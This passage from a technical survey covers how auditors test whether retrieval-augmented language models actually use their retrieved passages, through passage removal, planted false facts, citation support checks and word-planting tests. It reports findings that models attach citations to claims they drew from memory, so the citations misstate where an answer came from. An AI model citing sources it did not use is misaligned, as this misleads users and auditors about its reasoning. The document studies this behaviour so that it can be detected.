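Jain and Vedam also took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages, and removed each passage separately and then both. On average, F1 fell by 0.205 without one passage, by 0.186 without the other and by 0.493 without both. The drop from removing both was larger than the two separate drops combined.

Two things can produce this result. Some questions may depend on one passage and some on the other, so that each single removal affects only part of the set. Or the passages may be substitutes within a single question, so that the model needs only one of them. Jain and Vedam found that removing both passages reduced F1 by an average of only 0.046 more than the more harmful single removal for each question. That single removal must therefore have reduced F1 by about 0.45 on average, so most of the gap between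 0.2 and 0.49 arises because the important passage varies from question to question.

Passages still substituted for each other in 7 of the 51 cases (13.7%). In these cases, the model answered correctly with either passage removed, but not with both removed. One question asked for the name of a book series, and the retrieved passages included an article about the *Animorphs* series and another about one of its books. The model named the right series with either article missing, but a different series with both missing. A leave-one-out test, which removes one passage at a time, would have scored both articles as irrelevant.

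### Leave-one-out without an answer key

Jain and Vedam could check each new answer against a known correct one. An auditor working with a company's own documents may have no answer key, but can measure how far the answer moves from the original. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues do this in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024). Their method uses only text, so it works on closed models. They ran it on GPT-4o mini with passages from a company-style wiki.

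They first group passages that say nearly the same thing, so that a duplicate can't stand in for a removed passage. They then remove one group, have the model answer the question $m$ times, and compare each new answer $a_{i,j}$ with the original answer $a$. The contribution of group $i$ is

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(a, a_{i,j})$$

Here "sim" is a similarity score from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If three new answers have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the original answer, the group's contribution is 0.10.

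Repeating each prompt matters because the wording of answers varies even when nothing has changed. Fasolino sent identical prompts twice and got word-for-word identical answers in only 88.4% of 147 pairs, although just one pair differed in whether the answer was correct. An auditor who counted every change of wording as an effect would have seen an effect in more than a tenth of these pairs. Comparing answers by embedding similarity avoids most of that problem but can miss a real change. "Customers have fourteen days to return goods" and "Customers have thirty days to return goods" are very similar sentences, but they differ on the fact being tested. When the auditor cares about one claim, it is better to check whether the answer still makes that claim after the passage is removed.

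Saha Roy and colleagues finish by converting the contributions into shares that add up to 100%, with a setting that exaggerates the differences between groups. The shares help show a user which passage mattered most, but they hide cases where none did, because they add up to 100% even if the answer barely changes whichever group is removed. An auditor should therefore keep the raw contributions.

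The evidence that the method works is modest. On 364 questions, its top-scoring passage came from the page with the correct answer 79.9% of the time, or 79.1% without the grouping step. Picking the passage most similar to the answer achieved 77.2%, about ten fewer questions than the full method. The test also checks whether the method finds a page that supports the answer, which may not be the page the model used.

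Grouping duplicates is still a good idea for any removal test, because passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) raises the same problem for methods that fit scores to many ablations, since some of these methods assume that the documents are independent.

### When the answer survives removal

If the auditor removes the cited passage and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that passage, or it may have drawn the same fact from another passage or from memory. Removing every passage that states the fact narrows down these explanations, if the auditor can find them all and the prompt allows the model to answer from memory.

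| How the model produced the original answer | After removing the cited passage | After removing every passage with the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the cited passage, with no other copy and no memory of the fact | changes | changes |
| From the cited passage, while another passage repeats the fact | survives | changes |
| From another passage, while the cited one went unused | survives | changes |
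| From the cited passage, although the model also remembers the fact | survives | survives |
| From memory, while the cited passage went unused | survives | survives |

If the answer changes only when every copy of the fact is removed, it depended on the context. If the answer stays the same even then, the model can produce it without the context, and, as in the Berlin example, removal can't show whether it did so in the original run. To find out, the auditor would have to put a false fact in the passage.

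A changed answer is stronger evidence, but it can be misleading if the prompt forbids outside knowledge. A model might recall the answer from memory, look for a passage that agrees with it, and decline to answer if it finds none. Removing the passage would then produce a refusal, just as it would for a model that got the fact from the passage. The passage affected whether the claim appeared, but the fact came from memory. Repeating the removal with a prompt that permits outside knowledge would reveal this, because the model would still give the answer.

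### Changing the instruction instead of the passages

Leave-one-out with ten passages takes eleven requests per question, before any repeats. Another approach takes only three: one with the passages and an instruction to use nothing else (strict), one with the passages and permission to use other knowledge (soft), and one with no passages. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, did this with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B. They split medical and HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, which they call facets, and sorted these by which of the three modes succeeded.

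The clearest sign that a model used its passages is that it succeeds in strict mode but fails without passages. Elchafei and colleagues call the evidence "helpful" in these cases, and found this for 38.1% of the medical facets and 37.6% of the HotpotQA ones. They call the evidence "overridden" when the retriever finds relevant passages but the model succeeds only in soft mode or without passages. They found this for 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA ones, and conclude that models often ignore good evidence in favour of memory.

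That conclusion is probably too strong, because a passage can be relevant without containing the answer. In one of their examples, the question is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game. The best passage had a high relevance score of 0.82, but the model declined to answer in strict mode and named Billy Vessels in the other two modes. They label this overridden evidence. But their own measure of whether any retrieved passage supported that answer was 0.00, so the refusal may have been correct. Before counting such a case against the model, an auditor should read the passages to check that they contain the answer.

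Soft mode often scores higher than both strict mode and no passages. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.411 in strict mode, 0.427 with no passages and 0.609 in soft mode. It seems to have combined information from the passages with information from its training, so a single answer may draw on both.

In the remaining large group, which Elchafei and colleagues call "robust", the model gives the same correct answer in all three modes, so comparing them cannot show where the answer came from. This group made up 19.0% of the medical facets and 13.6% of the HotpotQA facets. The proportion should be much higher for current models, given how many medical exam questions GPT-5.6 answered without documents.

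## What does putting false facts in the passages reveal?

Unlike removing a passage, putting a false fact in it, called counterfactual substitution, forces the model to choose between two values. Suppose a shop has always allowed returns within thirty days, and an auditor changes the retrieved policy to forty-five. If the model answers forty-five, the number almost certainly came from the passage, because nothing in training would have linked it to this shop. An answer of thirty is harder to interpret.

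### Origins in entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They replaced every mention of that answer in the supporting passage with another entity, so that in one example the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept the questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and counted how often it now gave the original answer ($p_o$) or the substitute ($p_s$). The memorisation ratio is

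$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer in 30 of 100 edited cases, the substitute in 50 and something else in 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. The calculation excludes the 20 other answers.

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, an early Google language model that they had trained further on similar questions. On questions whose answers had appeared in that training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They also ran a control worth copying, replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This creates no conflict, yet at least 15% of the time T5 gave an answer that matched neither name. Some of these answers failed to match only because the comparison was strict about wording, but an edit can evidently change an answer without contradicting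 anything.

The choice of false fact also matters. Random substitutes can be absurd, as *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) illustrates with "Heartbreak Hotel" as the answer to which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models readily accept false evidence if it is coherent and convincing. But when some of the evidence agreed with the models' memory, they tended to favour it over the evidence that conflicted. If an auditor leaves a copy of the original fact in the passages, the model is therefore more likely to repeat it.

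To measure what affects whether a model gives a document's answer or its own, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models of that time 1,294 questions and supplied documents in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. On questions the model answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted the wrong document's value 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave to its own answer without the document, a measure of its confidence, the models adopted the document's value between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the type of question. Whether they adopted it also depended on how much the value had been changed. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document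 gave 300 mg.

When Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false value 38% of the time, down from 58% with the altered document alone in the same comparison. Some of the added documents may have contained the true value, which would make this another case of an unedited copy.

### The protocol step by step

Abbas and colleagues adapted substitution to measure where the claims in a RAG system's answers come from. Their procedure has five steps:

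1. Ask the question with five retrieved passages and record the answer.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number also appears in the question, since the model could read it there.
3. Replace the number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40 years.
4. Ask the question again with nothing else changed.
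5. Label the case contextual if the new answer gives the false value, parametric if it gives the original, and undetermined if it gives neither. If it gives both, the case is contextual when the model objects to the source and undetermined otherwise.

One edit changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages, so the case is parametric. Another edit changed the release of the first iPhone to 1967, and the same model repeated that date. This case is contextual, even though the answer is false.

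Abbas and colleagues had each model always choose the most likely token, so any change in the answer came from the edit. An auditor of a hosted model usually can't do this and has to run both the original and the edited prompt several times.

### How often the models kept the original value

The main results come from six open models answering 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Each model gave between 542 and 613 answers containing a number that the researchers could edit. The rate is the number of parametric cases divided by the total number of parametric and contextual cases, the same kind of ratio as $M_R$.

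| Model | Parametric cases | Decided cases | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size, although the intervals for the three largest models overlap and most of the evidence for the rise comes from the smallest and largest models. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B has almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B at nearly the same size.

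A larger model probably remembers more answers, which gives it more chances to use them. Of the 35 parametric cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 29 were claims that it could also produce without the passages. In the other six, the model oddly repeated a value that it couldn't produce unaided. The passages may have helped it recall the value, or may still have contained a clue to it.

These rates depend heavily on how false the false value is. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance on two models:

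| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years (near) | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years (far) | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that ignored the passages could not react to how far a false date was from the true one. So in the extra parametric cases at larger distances, the model most likely processed the false date and rejected it. For Qwen2.5-7B, such rejections could account for nearly 12 of the 16.3 points at the far setting. Even the near rate of 4.6% may include some rejections, so it is better read as a rough upper limit on how often the model ignored the passages than as an estimate.

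The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference, with rates between 7.7% and 9.3% for one to ten passages. But Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the citation format and so produce more claims that could be wrongly cited, but that doesn't obviously explain why a larger share of claims would come from memory. Whatever the explanation, an auditor should keep the prompt fixed.

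### Errors in the labels

The first version of the protocol edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029 in its text. If the model copied 2016 from the title, the test would wrongly count the answer as recall from training.

Abbas and colleagues found this fault when people checked 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels. The checkers disagreed with 18 labels, 15 of them because of the fault. Across the original runs, between 31% and 95% of cases labelled parametric still had the true value visible in a title or the question. Correcting the fault lowered the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

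When an auditor edits a company's files, the original value can remain in file names, captions and metadata dates as well as in titles. Other facts in a passage can also reveal it. If the passage gives someone's year of birth and age at death, a reader can still work out the original year of death after it has been changed.

Between 19% and 24% of records were undetermined, and the protocol provides no way to check whether they resemble the rest. For Qwen2.5-14B, that was about 125 of roughly 545 records. The share of all its records that came from memory would be about 10% if none of the undetermined ones did and about 33% if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but this range is much wider than the interval in the table, which reflects only the number of decided cases.

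After the correction, three annotators who were not authors judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the labels. They reached a majority verdict on 116 answers, and it matched the label on 82.8% of those. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% to 81% of items, so the labels are about as reliable as a human annotator, at least for this model. In 18 of the 20 disagreements with the labels, the protocol labeled the answer contextual and the annotators chose parametric. In 15 of those 18, the answer followed the passage but included an objection to it.

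The protocol also covers only claims that contain a number. About 70% of ASQA answers had a usable number, compared with 16.5% in ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, and 21.8% in QAMPARI, whose questions each have many answers. Qwen2.5-7B's rates on ELI5 and QAMPARI were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they rest on four and three parametric cases. Results for dates may not carry over to names. When Longpre and colleagues made deliberately nonsensical swaps, T5 kept the original answer more often if it was a number or date than if it was a name.

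### Reading a false fact and rejecting it

Qwen2.5-14B's answers often gave the false value with a warning that it might be wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model answered 2029, the year in the edited passages, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues call a case conflict-flagged if the answer contains the true value, the false value and an objection to the source. They found 140 such cases for Qwen2.5-14B, or 25.7% of its records. Llama-3.1-8B had five, Qwen2.5-7B had one, and the smaller models had none.

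In about four fifths of the cases the model flagged, the false value was an ordinary year that only the model's own knowledge contradicted, so it was not just detecting impossible dates. The model also flagged more cases as the change to the true value grew, from 43 at the near setting to 140 at the default and 193 at the far one.

These cases count as contextual because the answer asserts the false value. Leaving them out raises Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, so the result depends substantially on how objections are classified.

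They also show that a model can resist an edit because it has read the passage closely. Qwen2.5-14B evidently compared the passages with what it had learned and treated them as unreliable. If it had then given only the original value, its answer would have been labeled parametric.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet, a closed model, had to report what a document asserted. When the document contradicted the model's beliefs, Claude reported it as written 66.7% of the time under a direct prompt, but only 10.3% when told to reason first. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment, which it couldn't have done without reading it.

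When a model keeps the original value, it may have ignored the passage, rejected it, or found the value in text the auditor forgot to edit. The auditor can make rejection less likely by keeping the changes small and plausible, and can also repeat the test with an instruction to treat the passages as correct. If the model then reports the false value, it could find and use that part of the context, so its earlier answer is weaker evidence that it ignored the passage.

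Asking a model where its answer came from doesn't establish whether it used the retrieved passage. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models this question, using one-sentence documents that were true, false, irrelevant or neutral. After reading that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported the document as the source. After an unrelated sentence, they gave the same answer and reported their own knowledge. But the models already knew the capital, so they may have named the document because it supported the answer, not because they had used it. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also selected runs in which the report matched expectations, so they did not measure how often such reports are right.

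A smaller uncertainty remains when the model follows the false value, because it may still answer from memory when the passage agrees with its memory. This matters little to a shop that wants to know whether the assistant will follow an updated policy, but more to someone who wants to know how the model produced a particular sentence.

### Conflict tests on current closed models

Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. They note that the trend in the Qwen family suggests larger models would rely more on memory, but that nobody has tested whether they do. Recent results on closed models suggest that extrapolating from the trend would be a mistake.

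In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and put one false sentence before each. The table shows how often three closed models gave the false answer. The last two rows cover 100 of the questions.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False sentence, then the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
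| Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

The models could answer only 46% to 62% of these questions correctly unaided, so they often had no correct memory for the false sentence to override. But they followed the false sentence almost as often when the question was about a famous subject. For Claude and GPT-5.5, fame mattered only after the model had given an answer in an earlier turn. Claude then adopted the false answer on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about famous ones, which fits the effect of confidence that Wu and colleagues found.

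The instruction affected the results far more than anything else. Depending on the instruction, GPT-5.5 either always followed the document or almost never did, even though the document contained the same sentence. A substitution rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, which is a strong reason to test with the product's own instructions.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They used 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model in the study answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. Overall, they adopted the wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right one more often than the others.

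Across these questions and two older conflict datasets, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Those responses were much more likely to keep the model's original answer, so keeping it was often a sign that the model had processed the document and rejected its claim. A response that doesn't mention the conflict is not good evidence that the model failed to detect it, because Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers. An auditor who can't see the reasoning would miss those cases.

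In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic tasks. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This supports using subtle edits when the aim is to keep the model from rejecting the passage.

A convincing false passage can override a model's instructions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and supplied a passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. GPT-5.5 was misled far less in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that test gave it only a single sentence and warned it that the document might contain errors.

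Whether a model follows altered context can also depend on how hard the question is. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in database tables and compared accuracy on the original and altered versions. When the question only required looking up a cell, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 100% on both. On the hardest questions, which required more reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.0% on the original tables to 58.1% on the altered ones, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell only from 94.6% to 89.2%. An auditor who tests only simple lookups could therefore overestimate how reliably a model uses its context on harder questions.

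Using a language model as the judge can introduce another scoring error, because the judge has also learned facts in training. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer that matched the supplied passage as wrong because it was false in reality. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from true and false data. The judge that agreed best with people rated the output from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, while another judge's ratings showed a difference three to four times higher. For short answers, checking which of the two values appears is safer, as Abbas and colleagues did, though the check must handle cases such as "1982" appearing inside "1982–83".

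Planted conflicts also differ from what retrievers usually return. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) collected real claims and web evidence, and found that half of the retrieved passages took no clear position or were insufficient to decide the claim. Evidence against a claim often moved small open models further towards believing it in two older synthetic datasets, but rarely did so when the evidence was real. A substitution test still gives evidence of whether a model depends on its context, but how often the model resists planted facts is a poor guide to how often it ignores ordinary search results.

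### Facts that don't contradict memory

An auditor can keep the model from rejecting the false facts by choosing ones it has no basis for rejecting. Ready-made questions may not help. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) criticises two recent tools for generating RAG questions because they do nothing to exclude questions the model can already answer.

One solution is to use invented people, companies and events. *MemGym* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, originally used real documents, and models scored 0.70 to 0.85 even without access to the material they were supposed to remember. After fictional names and numbers replaced the real ones and some other parts of the pipeline were fixed, that score fell to 0.113, compared with 0.808 with full access. A large gap like this shows that the model gets its answers from the supplied material.

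Testing with invented facts can't show whether the model would use the retrieved passages if it had already learned an answer in training. The model learned nothing about an invented company, so the passage has no earlier answer to override. A model could score perfectly on invented facts and still answer questions about Berlin from its training instead of the passages.

Real facts from after training have the same limitation, and it is harder to be sure that the model doesn't know them. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which uses recent additions to the game Minecraft, points out that leaving a fact out of the retrieval index does not remove it from the model. The fact must also be later than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. But *WorldReasoner* (2026) notes that a stated cutoff is only a coarse guide to what a model knows. *NeoQA* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on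 weekly news quizzes without documents. The model's accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, several months before its reported cutoff of December 2023. Even on later news, it stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the four options. Such questions also become less reliable over time, since the next model may have trained on the answers.

The auditor should therefore ask the questions without passages first, whatever the stated cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 115 questions about law from after their cutoffs. Without retrieval, ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08 to 0.11. With retrieval from a collection of statutes, scores on all measures were between 0.78 and 0.88, so the retrieved text supplied most of what the models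 needed.

Facts that changed after training, such as a shop's shortened return period, are particularly useful because the auditor can test whether the model follows the passage or its training without planting anything false or implausible. But there are fewer such facts, and the auditor has to confirm that the model holds the old value. The result also applies only to facts that change, and Augenstein found models less responsive to retrieved text on those facts.

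| Test material | What the model's memory holds | What the test can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False version of a known fact | The true value | Which source wins when they disagree | Whether a model that resists has read the passage |
| Fact that changed after training | The old value | Whether the model follows a genuine update | How the model treats facts that stay the same |
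| New fact from after training | Probably nothing | Whether the model can use the passage | What happens when it already knows the answer |
| Invented entity or event | Nothing specific | Whether the model can use the passage | What happens when it already knows the answer |

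## Do citations show which passages the model used?

Removing passages or altering the facts in them tests a model's answers. Citations are a separate output that an auditor can check without changing the context, usually by seeing whether the cited passage supports the claim. A citation can pass this check even if the model never used the passage, so finding out how a model picks its citations takes a different test.

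### Checking whether the passage supports the claim

The auditor pairs each claim with the passage it cites and scores the pair. The scorer may be a large language model judge or an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts and estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence and its cited passage, and asked it to choose between full support, partial support and no support. In the prompt, they suggested checking whether the sentence would still be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it.

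A citation that passes the support check is correct, meaning that a reader will find the claim in the cited passage. A failure is more informative about the claim's provenance than a pass, because a faithful citation must at least be supported. An unsupported citation is therefore unfaithful however the model reached the answer. The model may still have taken the claim from another passage and printed the wrong citation number, so a failure doesn't show that the claim came from memory.

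The scores themselves are unreliable. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems. On 6,742 pairs that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's label, the two agreed 56% of the time. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the pairs, while people found none in 35%. GPT-4o therefore looks too lenient, but another person who reassessed 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges.

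More recent models have trouble with the same task. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that frontier models checking legal citations tend to mistake a passage on the same topic for one that supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports a similar problem in commercial research agents, whose citations had working links to relevant pages but often did not support the stated facts.

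A more expensive judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 pairs and found no statistically significant difference between them on factual support. However, the reference labels came from a panel of six language models, so the comparison measured agreement with other models, not with people. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a vote among judges doesn't solve the problem either, because judges apply different thresholds and averaging them doesn't reveal which threshold is right. An auditor who relies on support scores should label a sample by hand and compare the scores with those labels.

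### Remembered claims carry citations too

A citation would show that a model used a passage if models cited passages only for claims they took from them. Abbas and colleagues tested whether models do this by counting citations in their substitution experiment. They classed a claim as remembered if it kept the original value after the edit.

| Model | Remembered claims with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
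| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 of 491 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 of 27 (44%) | 206 of 388 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

The two smallest models often did not use the citation format. The other four cited between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, within a few points of the rate for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model took the claim from a passage.

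These models cited passages even for the remembered claims, although no passage still contained the value they gave. In the Seljuk Empire example, Qwen2.5-7B can't have picked its passages because they agreed with its date, so it probably picked them because they were about the Seljuks. That would fit van Dort and Heuss's finding that Llama-3.1-8B relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question when it cites.

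### Why support scores can't separate the two kinds of claim

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether support scores could tell remembered claims from retrieved ones. They used an entailment model to score each claim against every retrieved passage and kept the highest score. This score's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, which is no better than guessing. Three other entailment models performed about the same, and the average AUROC over all 24 combinations was 0.53. Checking only the cited passage also gave an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B.

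They explain that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with what it has written, so the citation is bound to pass. This is right for ordinary answers, where even a perfect checker would pass the citation because it tests for the same agreement that the model used to choose the passage.

Citations added to a finished draft don't necessarily show which passages the model used to write it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) scores systems that add citations this way on the same measures as systems that cite while writing, including citation correctness and coverage. These are sensible measures of whether a reader can verify the answer, but a system can score well on them even if the cited passages had no effect on the draft.

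However, the experiment is weak evidence for this argument, because Abbas and colleagues ran the checkers on the edited passages, where a remembered claim contradicts the passage it cites. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 remembered cases and in 96.5% of the cited cases where the model followed the passages. A simple program that searched the cited passage for the number in the claim would have had an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model instead gave the remembered claims a higher average score (0.329, against 0.214 for the others).

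At least part of the result must come from a weak verifier, although Abbas and colleagues write that it does not. The entailment models missed a contradiction between the claim and the passage, probably because both were about the same subject. A better verifier could fix that, but it still couldn't separate remembered from retrieved claims when the passages are unedited, because there is no contradiction to find. The program that searches for numbers would fail for the same reason.

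### The planting test

An auditor can learn how a model picks its citations by making a change that should not affect them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) did this by planting words from the model's answer in other passages. Their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, is an early version of the one that defined citation faithfulness.

A case from Khan and Bhuyan, who repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, shows the steps:

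1. **Get an answer.** Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model names Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about him.
2. **Plant some of its words elsewhere.** The auditor copies "Heath Ledger plays the" from the answer to the end of passage 4, which summarises an episode of a Batman cartoon. Passage 1 stays in place.
3. **Ask again.** The question and instructions stay the same.
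4. **Find the same claim in the new answer and read its citation.** The model again names Heath Ledger but now cites passage 4.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real user queries, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. They planted words in three kinds of passage. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for a different statement.

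The planted words had far more effect in a relevant passage than in a random one, so the model was not only matching words. A passage about the right film that also contains the actor's name starts to look like evidence, even if the name was only added at the end.

Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited the two passages it had cited before, plus a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address that now ended with "Carl Weathers". The Nixon citation is wrong, but the model still cited the other two passages. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so in their version the planted passage could be cited only in place of the original one.

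The percentages also leave out the 30% to 37% of cases where the model didn't repeat the original statement. Wallat and colleagues discarded these because they could no longer compare citations for the same statement. If we count them as cases where the model did not cite the planted passage, the 57% falls to 39%.

### Subtracting an unplanted control

A model might cite the doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted run with a control run that has the same context minus those words, and subtract:

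$$\text{Attributable rate} = \Pr(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - \Pr(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

Their main test planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Removing the words restores the original context exactly. Because they had the model always choose the most likely token, it must then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control citation rate is therefore zero, and the whole citation rate with the words planted is attributable to those words.

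A passage taken from a different question was not in the original context, so the control rate has to be measured. Khan and Bhuyan ran 7,625 such controls, and the models cited the passage from the other question in 17 of them.

Selection can also push the control rate up to 100%. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, and first counted any citation of the passage anywhere in the new answer. The citation rates were 79% to 90%, but the control rate was 100% because they had selected only passages that the model already cited. Subtracting the control rate gave a negative effect on all four datasets, of 10 to 21 points. The high citation rates came from the selection rule, so they are not evidence of post-rationalisation. If anything, the planted words made the model a little less likely to keep citing those passages.

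When Khan and Bhuyan instead counted a citation only if it was attached to the claim that supplied the planted words, the control rate dropped to about zero and a real effect appeared. The attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B in the table are all scored this way.

| Dataset | Retrieved passage not cited for the claim | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
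| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The figures in the last column come from small samples, except those for RAGTruth. RAGTruth's rates might be lower because it uses web text, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia, or because its answers are longer. A model's planting rate can vary from one collection of documents to another.

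It is less clear what the control implies for the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found with passages already cited for something else. They say they counted citations for the specific statement, which should avoid the worst of the problem. But they ran no control, and a model that attaches several citations to many short phrases might well have cited the same passage for a neighbouring phrase if run again.

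Random variation can also make planted words appear to change a hosted model's citations. If a model cites passage 4 for a claim in 20% of runs, it probably won't cite it in the auditor's first run, so the auditor picks passage 4 as the uncited passage and plants words in it. Even if the words have no effect, the model will cite passage 4 in about 20% of the new runs. Khan and Bhuyan could rule this out because their model always chose the most likely token, a setting many hosted models no longer allow. Without that setting, an auditor should run the unplanted prompt as many times as the planted one and exclude the run used to pick the passage.

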